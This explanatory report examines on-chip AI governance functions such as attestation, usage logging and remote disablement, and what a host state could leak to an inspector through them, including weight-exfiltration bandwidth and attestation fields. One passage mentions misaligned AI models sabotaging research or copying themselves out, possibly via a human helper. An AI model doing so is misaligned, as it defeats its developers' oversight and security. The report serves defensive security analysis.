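# What on-chip AI governance mechanisms could leak or sabotage, and how an inspected state can guard against it

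## Why an inspected state fears verification functions on its AI chips

On-chip governance mechanisms are functions in an AI chip that let an outside party check or limit what the chip is doing. Governments want to use them to enforce export rules, and researchers have proposed that states use them to check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. The state whose chips and data centres are inspected is the host, and the state or body that does the checking is the inspector (technical papers usually call them the Prover and the Verifier). Even a host that intends to comply fully has reason to worry about these functions, because a channel that carries evidence of compliance might also carry secrets, and a switch that stops forbidden work can also stop permitted work.

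Suppose a state has a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for modern AI, designed by a company in a rival state. During negotiations over limits on the largest AI projects, the rival proposes that both sides turn on verification functions in their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, and at that price the accelerators alone cost $3 billion. The state could hardly ask for an exemption on grounds of size, because the paper proposes starting verification at thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Its security reviewer therefore has to work out what the rival would learn from each function and what the rival could do with it.

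### What the chips hold and what they sign

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, the accelerators repeatedly run the model on data and adjust the weights to improve its output. In inference, they apply the finished weights to new inputs, such as a user's question. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for months, but copying it takes only a file transfer, and whoever has the weights can run the model. The accelerators need the weights for both training and inference, so a working cluster always holds its owner's most valuable secret.

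The verification functions use a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly rebuild the file from the hash alone. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to confirm that a device runs the exact software they approved. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret number, the private key, can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A chip with its own private key can sign reports about itself.

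Signatures also determine who controls the chip. Most of the proposals depend on secure boot, which allows a chip to run only system software that carries an approved signature. Baker and colleagues point out that the vendor normally gives this approval. In the example, the host's vendor is a company under the rival's jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could approve the software instead where the parties do not trust the vendor. This would reassure an inspector, but the host would then depend on the rival's inspectorate instead of the rival's company.

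There are four verification functions. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it has loaded. Usage logging records what the chip has run, from counts of operations up to workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, data and model behind a result. Location verification narrows down where a chip could be, usually by timing its replies to a server at a known place. Remote disablement slows or stops a chip unless it receives a valid permission, which somebody must keep renewing.

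*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. This division is useful for engineers, but a host should not rely on it too heavily, because designers can combine the functions. Baker and colleagues describe one such combination, in which chips throttle their own performance unless they receive periodic confirmation of compliance. The inspector signs that confirmation after looking at the workload certificates, so a host that stopped supplying certificates would soon have no useful chips. In this arrangement, logging affects the host's control over its chips as well as confidentiality.

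### Certification against authentication

Arms-control engineers faced a similar problem long before AI, when they tried to build instruments that would confirm a host's declaration about a nuclear warhead without showing the inspector how the host had made the warhead. They developed the information barrier, which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep the host's classified information from the inspectors while still promoting an accurate assessment of its declaration. The measuring electronics sit behind the barrier, and only an agreed result comes out, such as whether the quantity of some material is above a threshold.

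Two terms from that work apply directly to AI chips. Certification is how the host satisfies itself that a verification device reveals only what the parties agreed and can do no harm. Authentication is how the inspector satisfies itself that the device and its data are genuine and unaltered. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), Brotz of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reduces both to the same test: the equipment must have the agreed functions and no others.

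In principle, authentication by the inspector and certification by the host are largely compatible. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) lists fourteen design principles, including simplicity, open design and complete documentation, and finds that only two matter to one side alone. The two sides conflict over custody of the device. The inspector wants it sealed, since a host with access could make it report compliance regardless of the truth. The host wants to open it and read everything it sends, since any part the host does not understand might be collecting secrets. Neither will accept a "black box" from the other, and each wants the last private inspection before the device goes into use. Only one side can have that inspection, and the other cannot know what was changed or added during it.

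MacArthur and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by building several identical devices instead of one. Both parties design the device together, and the host certifies a batch of copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to take apart, while the rest stay under joint seal as spares. The host has examined every copy, so it knows what it is letting into its facility, but it cannot tell in advance which copy the inspector will use.

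Suppose the host rigs five of ten copies and the inspector dismantles one at random. The host succeeds only if the working copy is rigged and the dismantled one is clean, which has a probability of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the probability drops to about 6%. Both figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy always exposes it, which is optimistic. The inspector never reaches certainty. MacArthur and colleagues accept this because, in their account, the host requires total confidence in certification while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They also warn that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that it works only if both sides watch the copies without interruption.

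Britain and Norway have some practical experience with joint design. The UK government (2012) reported that in 2009 they had two prototypes of an information barrier, one built in each country to a jointly agreed design, and that a second jointly agreed system followed in 2010. But the problem is not considered solved even for warheads. US expert groups took it up in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Tolk and Benz, 2018) described it as a continuing challenge.

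### Why AI chips make the conflict worse

A warhead inspection instrument is separate from the warhead, has one job and can be simple. Under MacArthur and colleagues' principles, it should also hold no sensitive information once the power is off. On-chip verification loses most of these advantages because, as Baker and colleagues observe, the same chips run the AI workload and verify it. The host must therefore certify the same device that holds its model weights. In a nuclear inspection, a barrier separates the secret from the inspector's result, but on an accelerator the barrier, the secret and the reporting function share the same silicon and much of the same firmware.

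The host also cannot rule out hidden functions by looking inside the chip. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and the test of "no additional functions" applies to all of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) says it may be extremely difficult to prove that new on-chip mechanisms have no covert purposes. Outsiders can scarcely scrutinise how leading chips are designed and produced. Nobody can feasibly check the entire structure of a finished chip, and methods that might do so would destroy it. The paper also warns that a sender could secretly modify a shipment of chips to serve its own strategic goals.

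Random selection helps less with AI chips than with warhead instruments. The host could tear down a sample of its 100,000 accelerators, but it would need a trusted design to compare them with. Joint development could provide one, but the rival's leading chip company would have to reveal its most closely guarded work to a foreign government.

Brotz suggests classing treaty equipment as host-provided or monitor-provided according to which party last had sole control of it. An AI accelerator fits this rule awkwardly, because it is made in a factory that the rival's company directs and then spends years in a data centre that the host controls. Both sides can reasonably distrust the same chip, the host because of who made it and the inspector because the host has controlled it since.

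The chip's ordinary work raises the stakes again. A state can take a suspect warhead instrument out of service and lose an inspection. If it takes its accelerators out of service it loses its AI industry for as long as they are off, and it cannot always repair them, because hardware flaws usually outlast any software fix. To show what replacement might cost, Baker and colleagues take roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, about four million, and arrive at $120 billion. They report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware trust. (Confidential computing means hardware features that keep data private during processing, even from the machine's operator.)

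Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. He points to a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined jointly inspected code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He doubts it is good enough for state secrets. Companies built these features for commercial customers, and he would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. A host in a great-power agreement has to plan for such adversaries.

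One response is to move verification off the accelerator and into separate, simpler devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway at the data centre's outside connection that records hashes of all traffic through it, so that the host can later show that its declared workloads match those hashes. This restores some of the separation between instrument and secret that warhead inspections had. The devices would still need certification. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, external monitors could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

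### Export enforcement and reciprocal agreements

How much a host should fear a verification function also depends on why the function is there, and public debate tends to conflate two settings. In export-control enforcement, a chip's maker or the maker's government wants to know whether chips have reached barred buyers. In a reciprocal agreement, two or more states accept limits and each checks that the others comply.

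Most real disputes so far have come from export enforcement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts that US rules of October 2022 stopped exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, that Nvidia released the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits, and that a 2023 revision restricted those too. Washington has since approved the more powerful H200 for selected customers in return for a 25% fee on sales. These rules govern sales but provide no way to see where a chip ends up. *5G CATS* (2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia GPUs worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. It also describes an indictment, public since an arrest on 1 October 2026, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment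 records months or years later.

American legislators understandably want AI chips to report their own location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would require. China's concern is just as understandable, and in 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. In this setting, the state receiving the chips has not negotiated any terms. It has no right to certify the reporting function and no comparable view into American data centres, so its only real protection is to refuse the chips.

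Most design papers are written with agreements in mind under which states inspect each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a typical example, proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and an added processor so that states can make verifiable commitments to one another. MacArthur and colleagues identify two restraints in such agreements that export enforcement lacks. Each state is host and inspector in turn, which discourages either from abusing its role, and either can veto a design that fails to meet its needs. But no such agreements exist yet for AI. Ansari finds that the international proposals are still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, whereas the export controls are in force. Some of the engineering literature also defers the host's objections; *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, expressly does not assess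 friction over sovereignty.

Some proposals fall between agreed verification and export controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that produce the most advanced chips, which could require location checks and a co-processor that needs regular signed certificates from a counterparty. The members would have agreed to these requirements, but a buyer outside the group would be in much the same position as a buyer under export controls.

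Reciprocity also gives the inspected state less protection when only one side designs the chips. In the example of the 100,000 accelerators, both states would accept the same functions and the same inspections, but only the rival's industry could have added something undisclosed to the chips, and it could have done so in both states' chips. A host that ran chips of its own design would avoid this worry, but the inspector would then have to worry about backdoors that let the chips' owner get round the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may need to check for such backdoors by examining the chip designs and testing randomly selected chips against them.

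## Listing the secrets at risk and how much data each would take to steal

In the example of the 100,000 accelerators, the host's security reviewer needs to know which secrets are at risk before judging any proposed function. An inspector or a chip supplier could obtain the model weights, but could also learn how the host trains its models, what customers ask of them, what the machines are used for, where they are and when they are busy. A large model's weights fill a disk, while one bit is enough to reveal whether a site is running. The reviewer needs to know these sizes because the simplest protection, a cap on how much data may leave the building, works only for large secrets.

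### What a rival would gain

Stolen weights would spare a rival the cost of training. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. This is an assumption about the attacker, not a valuation of the weights, but it suggests what they think a state might spend. They also expect that as models begin to automate AI research, a developer will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A thief would then gain the same research ability, and the harm would be military as well as commercial.

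A thief still needs chips to run the model. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so stolen weights are worth most to a state that already has large data centres. Some weights are already public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A host that runs only Kimi K3 need not list the weights as a secret, apart from any changes it has made to them.

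Stolen training methods would mainly help a rival developer, which could skip the experiments that failed. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on remote work, travel and communication as possible protections, and says that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. It leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth these measures.

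Thiergart and colleagues count a model's inputs as critical assets because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor in it. They also count its outputs, because a rival could train an imitation on them. The harm from stolen customer data depends on the customer. A retailer's questions are commercially sensitive, but a single question from a defence ministry could be a military secret.

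A cryptographic key is as valuable as what it unlocks. Under the draft standard, for example, large transfers between secure sites travel on encrypted physical media, so someone who intercepted a drive containing model weights would need only the key to read them. Some key thefts would also harm the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts a chip's private key could fake that chip's location. Keys are therefore one of the few secrets on this list that both sides want to protect.

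The remaining secrets are facts about the host's operations: the purpose of a workload, the size of the cluster, its location and its times of heavy use. Some would interest commercial competitors, but their value is mostly military. A rival who learned the purpose of a workload could tell whether the cluster serves a chatbot or a weapons laboratory. A sudden rise in use could indicate a new training run or preparations for a military operation.

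Baker and colleagues think a state reveals less sensitive information by declaring which data centres it owns than by declaring what those centres do, since a competitor can't make direct use of an address. They acknowledge that an adversary could turn the declared sites into military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. They add that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because engineers design missile silos to survive an attack and few data centres have comparable protection.

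### The size of each secret

A message of *n* bits can distinguish between 2ⁿ possibilities, so the number of bits needed to leak a fact is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, and 2²⁹ is about 537 million, so 29 bits are enough to pick out one square kilometre. For a model's weights, the number of bits is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one.

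Models process text as tokens, which are words and word fragments. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to store before compression. The table applies that figure to a training set of 7 trillion tokens, the amount used for Qwen2, an earlier Chinese model.

| Secret | Who would gain | Main harm | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
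| Training data, 7 trillion tokens | Rival developers | Commercial | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits (15 terabytes) |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | Rival developers, armed forces | Both | 8 × 10¹² bits (1 terabyte) |
| Written training recipe | Rival developers | Commercial at first | 10⁴ to 10⁷ bits (kilobytes to megabytes) |
| One customer request of 1,000 tokens | Competitors, intelligence services | Depends on the customer | 17,000 bits (2 kilobytes) |
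| Site activity, hour by hour for a year | Armed forces, intelligence services | Military | 8,760 bits (1 kilobyte) |
| Cryptographic key | Anyone who holds what it locks | Both | 256 bits |
| Location to within a square kilometre | Armed forces | Military | 29 bits |
| Cluster size to the nearest thousand chips, up to a million | Competitors, armed forces | Both | 10 bits |
| Purpose of a workload, out of 16 categories | Intelligence services | Military | 4 bits |
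| Whether a site is active now | Armed forces | Military | 1 bit |

The figure for weights is the least stable. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the released Kimi K3 files at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 8. A smaller version published since, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, would take about 0.9 terabytes if the whole model were stored at the 2.5 bits in its name. A thief could accept a still rougher copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of performance. The models tested were far smaller than a trillion parameters, so the upper figure is uncertain, but a cautious reviewer should plan for it. Compressing a trillion-parameter model 100 times would shrink it from 2 terabytes, at 16 bits per parameter, to 20 gigabytes.

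### What a cap on outgoing data protects

If a data centre caps its outgoing data at 10 gigabytes, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything, whatever the method of attack, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that the AI company Anthropic already uses such limits. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempted theft. They say this requires the model to be substantially larger than the outputs the site needs to send.

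Suppose the host in the example lets each accelerator send the inspector one kilobyte a day, which is enough for a signature and a couple of dozen hashes. Together, 100,000 accelerators would send 100 megabytes a day. If hidden functions filled every report entirely with stolen data, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Stealing the 20-gigabyte version would take only 200 days, and the model may still be valuable by then. The reviewer should therefore set the cap for the whole site, because many chips can each send a different piece of the same model.

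Cutting the allowance to one byte per chip per day would stretch the 200 days to almost 550 years. The inspector would get less evidence, since one byte can't even hold a signature, and most of the checking would have to happen inside the host's facility. The smaller allowance would also do almost nothing to protect the small secrets. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so 32 chips could send it in a day, and four chips could send the location. Even a single daily verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" could in principle reveal the location in 29 days, if a hidden function controlled the answers. How much data could be hidden in real reports depends on their format and timing.

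A cap can therefore protect weights and large data collections, but not a key or a location. For these, the host has to keep the secret away from any component that writes outgoing messages, or ensure that the inspector knows every permitted message in advance. The draft standard takes the first approach for keys, keeping them in a dedicated secure element in the accelerator that the surrounding server cannot read. A cap only partly protects training recipes and customer requests. A tight one might keep a long document inside, but the most valuable part of a recipe could be one sentence or one number.

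How long a secret matters also affects the choice. The host can change an ordinary encryption key within hours of a suspected leak, and a model loses value as better ones appear. But the host cannot move a data centre whose location has leaked, or change an identity key that the manufacturer has burned into a chip. The reviewer should be strictest about secrets that are both small and permanent.

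A cap does little to prevent outsiders from copying a model by querying it through its public interface. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which outsiders recovered approximate weights or details of a model's architecture this way over time. Others have trained imitations on a model's answers, although Brown and colleagues note that these typically perform much worse than the original. A company that sells access to its model already accepts this risk, with or without an inspector.

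### Who could reach each secret

The adversaries differ in what they can access and how they get the data out. The inspector can legitimately see everything in the agreed reports. It may also supply the tests that run on the host's models, approve the chips' system software and send people to the site. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear inspections, the host's representatives stay with the inspectors throughout.

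A chip designer can plant a weakness that appears in every copy of the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think subtle flaws might be even harder to spot in a device's physical defences, because designing such defences is a less established science than cryptography. The designer could hide a function that reads weights, data and code as the chip processes them. But if the host has cut the cluster off from outside networks, the function can get this information out only through a permitted message.

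The manufacturer can alter all the chips or only a chosen batch. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that bypass every other security mechanism. Their standard also relies on identity keys that are added to the chip at this stage. Whoever controls that step could keep a copy of the keys, and then no data would need to leave the host's site.

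An outside hacker has to break in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. A verification function would be worth exploiting to a hacker only if that were easier or less risky than using existing routes. The cap is most useful against this adversary. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, for instance, the hacker has already reached the unencrypted weights but still has to send them out over the network.

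An insider can get around a network limit by carrying model weights out on a portable drive. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would fit on one, so the host also needs searches and supervision. The draft standard requires two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. It also treats misaligned or compromised AI models as insider threats, since they might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. A model can't carry a drive, so the network limit does restrain it unless it finds a human helper.

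Some of these roles overlap in the example. The designer is a company in the inspecting state, whose government could have a function planted in the chips and collect its output through the inspector's reports. Acting alone, the designer would have no way to get data out of an isolated cluster, and the inspector would have no access to the weights. Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model might require only one compromised device. The reviewer should therefore ask what the adversaries could do together, and assume that any message to the inspector also reaches the rival's intelligence services.

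### What a rival can see already

It is fairer for the inventory to count only what running the function would add to what the rival already knows. Counting every fact in a report as a new loss would make almost any function look dangerous. The rival already knows a good deal about large data centres.

Epoch AI now estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's largest AI data centres without an inspector's access. Its analysts estimate a site's power by measuring its cooling equipment, which is hard to hide at this scale, in satellite and aerial images. They check the result against permits and company statements, then work out the likely computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI's data-centre hub opened in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which it estimated held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide (an H100-equivalent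 is the peak computing performance of one Nvidia H100).

The estimates are rough. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has about 200,000 accelerators and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The published figure works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, so the host's 100,000 accelerators would need about 150 megawatts. That is above the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation starts to call a data centre hyperscale. A rival with satellites would very probably find such a site's cooling plant if it knew roughly where to look.

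Images can also contradict what an owner says. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that even the foundations were unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines where the permits allowed 15. Outsiders sometimes also estimate the number of chips at a site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an estimate of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors operating at one site, based on the connected turbines, how little construction remained and Elon Musk's tweets.

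But most of this evidence comes from American sites with public permits and owners who discuss them openly. 404 Media notes that permit laws vary even within the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that in China a rectangular building often covers the electrical substation, though the cables remain visible. The Federation also finds ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to discovering unknown sites or following a finished site's operations. Such imagery shows the building and the cooling plant but not the chips inside. An intelligence service may learn more than public researchers can, using its own satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. The host can therefore assume that its rival knows at least as much as the public estimates show.

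The company that sold the 100,000 accelerators knows how many it shipped and to whom, and shipping and payment records can show where servers went next, as in the Malaysia and Singapore case. A function that reported the number of chips would therefore give the supplier's government little that it could not get from the sales ledger, unless the host had since moved or resold some of the chips.

A location report accurate to a square kilometre would give a rival almost no new information about a known 150-megawatt site, but it would be a serious loss for a small military cluster in an ordinary building. The number of bits leaked is a poor guide to this difference. A rival that already knew a site's power was between 200 and 500 megawatts would need only about five more bits to fix the figure to within 10 megawatts, and a rival that had narrowed a hidden site down to 16 buildings would need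 only four bits to identify the right one. The reviewer has to judge a leak by what it would let the rival do that it could not do before.

Besides adding precision, a chip could report its activity every hour, whereas a satellite image may be weeks old. The host could also deny an analyst's estimate, but not a report signed by the chip. For the site in the example, hourly activity and the purpose of its workloads are therefore much more sensitive than its address. So are the weights, which no satellite or sales record can reveal. Training methods are harder to rank, because a rival might get them more easily by recruiting one of the host's engineers than by deciphering chip reports.

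By the same test, the two sides' interests clash most over sites the inspector has not found. A report on a site that everyone can see does the host little harm, but the inspector also learns little from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that covert data centres may be difficult to detect, so the inspector would learn most from reports on undiscovered sites. A host with military secrets would most want to withhold the locations of those sites.

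## Judging what an attestation report reveals

Attestation seems to be the least intrusive of the four verification functions, because the chip's signed statement need not include anything about the host's models, data or customers. The host's reviewer still has to check each item in the statement for anything a rival could not already learn from satellites and sales records. The reviewer also has to trace where the statement goes after it leaves the chip, because the usual way of checking it involves the chip's vendor.

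### One attestation from start to finish

When an accelerator powers on, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. That program loads the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, after secure boot checks the firmware's signature. The chip also hashes each piece of software as it loads and adds the hash, called a measurement, to a protected record. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the record as tamper-evident, since later software cannot rewrite it undetected.

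The inspector requests the measurements by sending a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed reply. Without the nonce, the host could save one good report and keep resending it while the chip ran something else. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes this exchange for the generation that includes the H100. The driver, the software a server uses to control its GPU, passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns the signed measurements.

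The inspector then has to establish whose key signed the report. The chip holds a secret key from the factory and uses it to certify the key that signs the report. The vendor certifies the chip, and this chain of certificates ends at the vendor's root key, whose public half is published. Without the chain, as Gloria Z notes, the inspector would know only that some key had signed the hash.

In the last step, the inspector compares the measurements with reference values. Nvidia generates these values when it builds each version of its driver and firmware, then signs them. A match shows that the chip is running what Nvidia released. This is useful for authentication but does little for certification, because the host still doesn't know whether the release is harmless.

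### What each field gives away

Intel (2026) publishes a sample attestation result for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines the fields. A verification service issues this kind of result after checking the chip's own report. The table covers the fields that matter to a host.

| Field | Value in Intel's sample | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | A 48-digit number | Which physical chip replied, and through sales records who bought it |
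| Hardware model | GB100 | The chip's generation and rough performance |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | How promptly the host updates, and which known flaws it has not fixed |
| Firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | The same, for the software beneath the driver |
| Secure boot and debugging | On; disabled | Whether the host has opened the chip for low-level testing |
| Measurement result | Success | Whether the driver and firmware match the vendor's values |
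| Nonce | 64 characters | Nothing, if the inspector chose it |
| Links to network switches | Optional, not in the sample | How the host has wired its chips together |

The identity number is the most revealing part of the report. It holds about 160 bits, when 17 would be enough to tell 100,000 chips apart, but its permanence matters more than its length. In Intel's sample, the certificate that identifies the chip expires at the end of the year 9999, so an inspector who keeps old reports can follow a chip throughout its working life. The rival would gain little from learning which chips were at the 150-megawatt site in the example. But if 2,000 of the numbers stopped appearing, it would know how many chips had gone and roughly when, and if those numbers later appeared in reports from elsewhere, it would know where the chips went.

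The version numbers cause a more direct conflict. Gloria Z argues that inspectors need them because, as soon as a vendor patches a flaw, any machine with the older version should count as insecure. But a hacker could use the same numbers to pick a target. The host could instead reveal only whether the version is on an approved list, which would give the inspector most of what it needs.

A failed check can reveal more than a successful one. In version 1.0 of Nvidia's format, the result of a failed remote check could include the chip's actual measurements next to the expected ones, so a host that had modified its driver might have shown the vendor a fingerprint of the modified version. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 do not list that field. Nvidia still measures proprietary structures it calls "signed opaque data". To certify the chip, the host would have to ask Nvidia to explain or remove them.

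The entry for one accelerator in the sample is about two kilobytes, twice the daily allowance in the earlier example. Most of it is true-or-false values that are the same for every compliant chip, and the format has a single field for the overall result. The host would like to send only that field, but the inspector would then have to trust whoever calculated it.

### Using a hash to confirm a guess

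None of these fields identifies a model or a workload. The server's central processor (CPU) produces the hash of the host's own software by starting the job in a protected virtual machine and measuring what it loads. Intel recommends combining this measurement with the GPU's in a composite report.

A rival with its own copy of a file can hash it and look for a match in the host's reports. If the host runs a publicly available program for serving AI models, the rival could hash every released version and learn which one the host uses. The same method works on private files with few possible contents. If the rival knew all of the measured software except a setting that recorded the workload's purpose, and that setting had 16 possible values, the rival could identify the value in at most 16 attempts.

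A rival can't use this kind of guessing on private software unless it has a copy, but it can still compare the host's hashes with each other. If the servers behind 98,000 accelerators report one hash and those behind the other 2,000 report another, the host is probably running a separate project. A change in a hash also shows when the host updated its software.

The host can prevent guessing by adding a long secret random number to the software before the chip hashes it. But then the inspector can't recognise approved software either. The host would have to reveal the number later, or both sides would have to trust a device inside the facility to make the comparison.

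The inspector, meanwhile, has reasons to want the hash to cover more. Gloria Z points to the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which emphasised that settings left out of the hash could change how the software behaved. Each setting added to the hash is one more thing for a rival to guess.

A perfect hash would also cover only one virtual machine, and the host could run another beside it. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre, at 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That number of operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In the host's cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 1% would reach the threshold in under 12 days. The inspector is therefore unlikely to accept attestation without some record of how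 the host uses the chips' time.

### What the vendor's server learns

In the usual procedure, the chip's report goes to a verification server that Nvidia runs. According to the service's privacy notice, Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to provide the service, or for security or troubleshooting. An IP address often gives a rough location. In the example, the vendor is a company in the rival state, so a promise to delete the data would not reassure the host much.

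Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so one check of the whole cluster would take 12,500 requests. A vendor that counted the requests would know roughly how many accelerators the host was running. If the host checked its chips at the start of every job, the times of the requests would also show when the site was busy. The previous section ranked that information well above the site's address in sensitivity. Routing the requests through another country would hide the IP address but not the identity numbers.

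Other requests carry information too. A page by the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, shows a request for reference values whose web address contains the exact firmware version of a network card. Nvidia plans to require an account for its attestation services, which would attach a customer's name to each request.

This dependence also gives the vendor some power over the host. When Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's composite check returns an error instead of a result. A host that had agreed to daily attestations could then appear to break the agreement because a company in the rival state had a fault or followed an order to stop the service.

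### What confidential computing protects

In confidential computing, the processor sets aside an enclave, a region of memory that it encrypts with keys the rest of the machine never holds. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

For confidential computing, the H100 relies on an enclave in an Intel or AMD CPU, which exchanges encrypted data with the GPU, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). On Blackwell, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection covers the CPU, the GPU's memory, the link between them and the links among GPUs. It protects the model weights, users' prompts, the model's answers and the intermediate results. The GPU releases the keys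 for a session only after attestation passes.

Cloud customers buy confidential computing to protect their data from whoever operates the machines. In an inspection, the host operates the machines and already knows its own weights, so it has less need of this protection. Confidential computing would still help the host if a hacker took over a server's operating system, and an inspector could use an enclave to run a test that the host could not read. But the accelerator has to decrypt data to calculate with it, so confidential computing does not protect the host against a function hidden in the accelerator. It also does not stop approved software inside the enclave from sending data elsewhere.

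Both sides still have to trust the vendor's keys. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept, because anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist. In the example, the rival's government could order the vendor to produce such reports as false evidence that the host had run forbidden software. The host could protect itself by adding its own signature to every report it sends and negotiating an agreement under which reports without that signature are invalid.

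### How strong the protection is

Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than the other five approaches to verification they compare. They also warn of severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers, and cite the broken Intel module and the 55 vulnerabilities mentioned earlier. They want chipmakers to adopt dedicated, open-source designs for secure boot and confidential computing that many outsiders have examined.

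A vulnerability count is weak evidence by itself. Gloria Z points out that all complex systems have bugs and that a large number need not mean the approach is broken. Vendors patch many of them, and the count depends partly on how hard researchers look. Researchers can also examine only part of Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component was open source, and had to piece together a description from incomplete documents and speculate about parts its experiments could not reach. So a short list of known flaws in the GPU would not be very reassuring.

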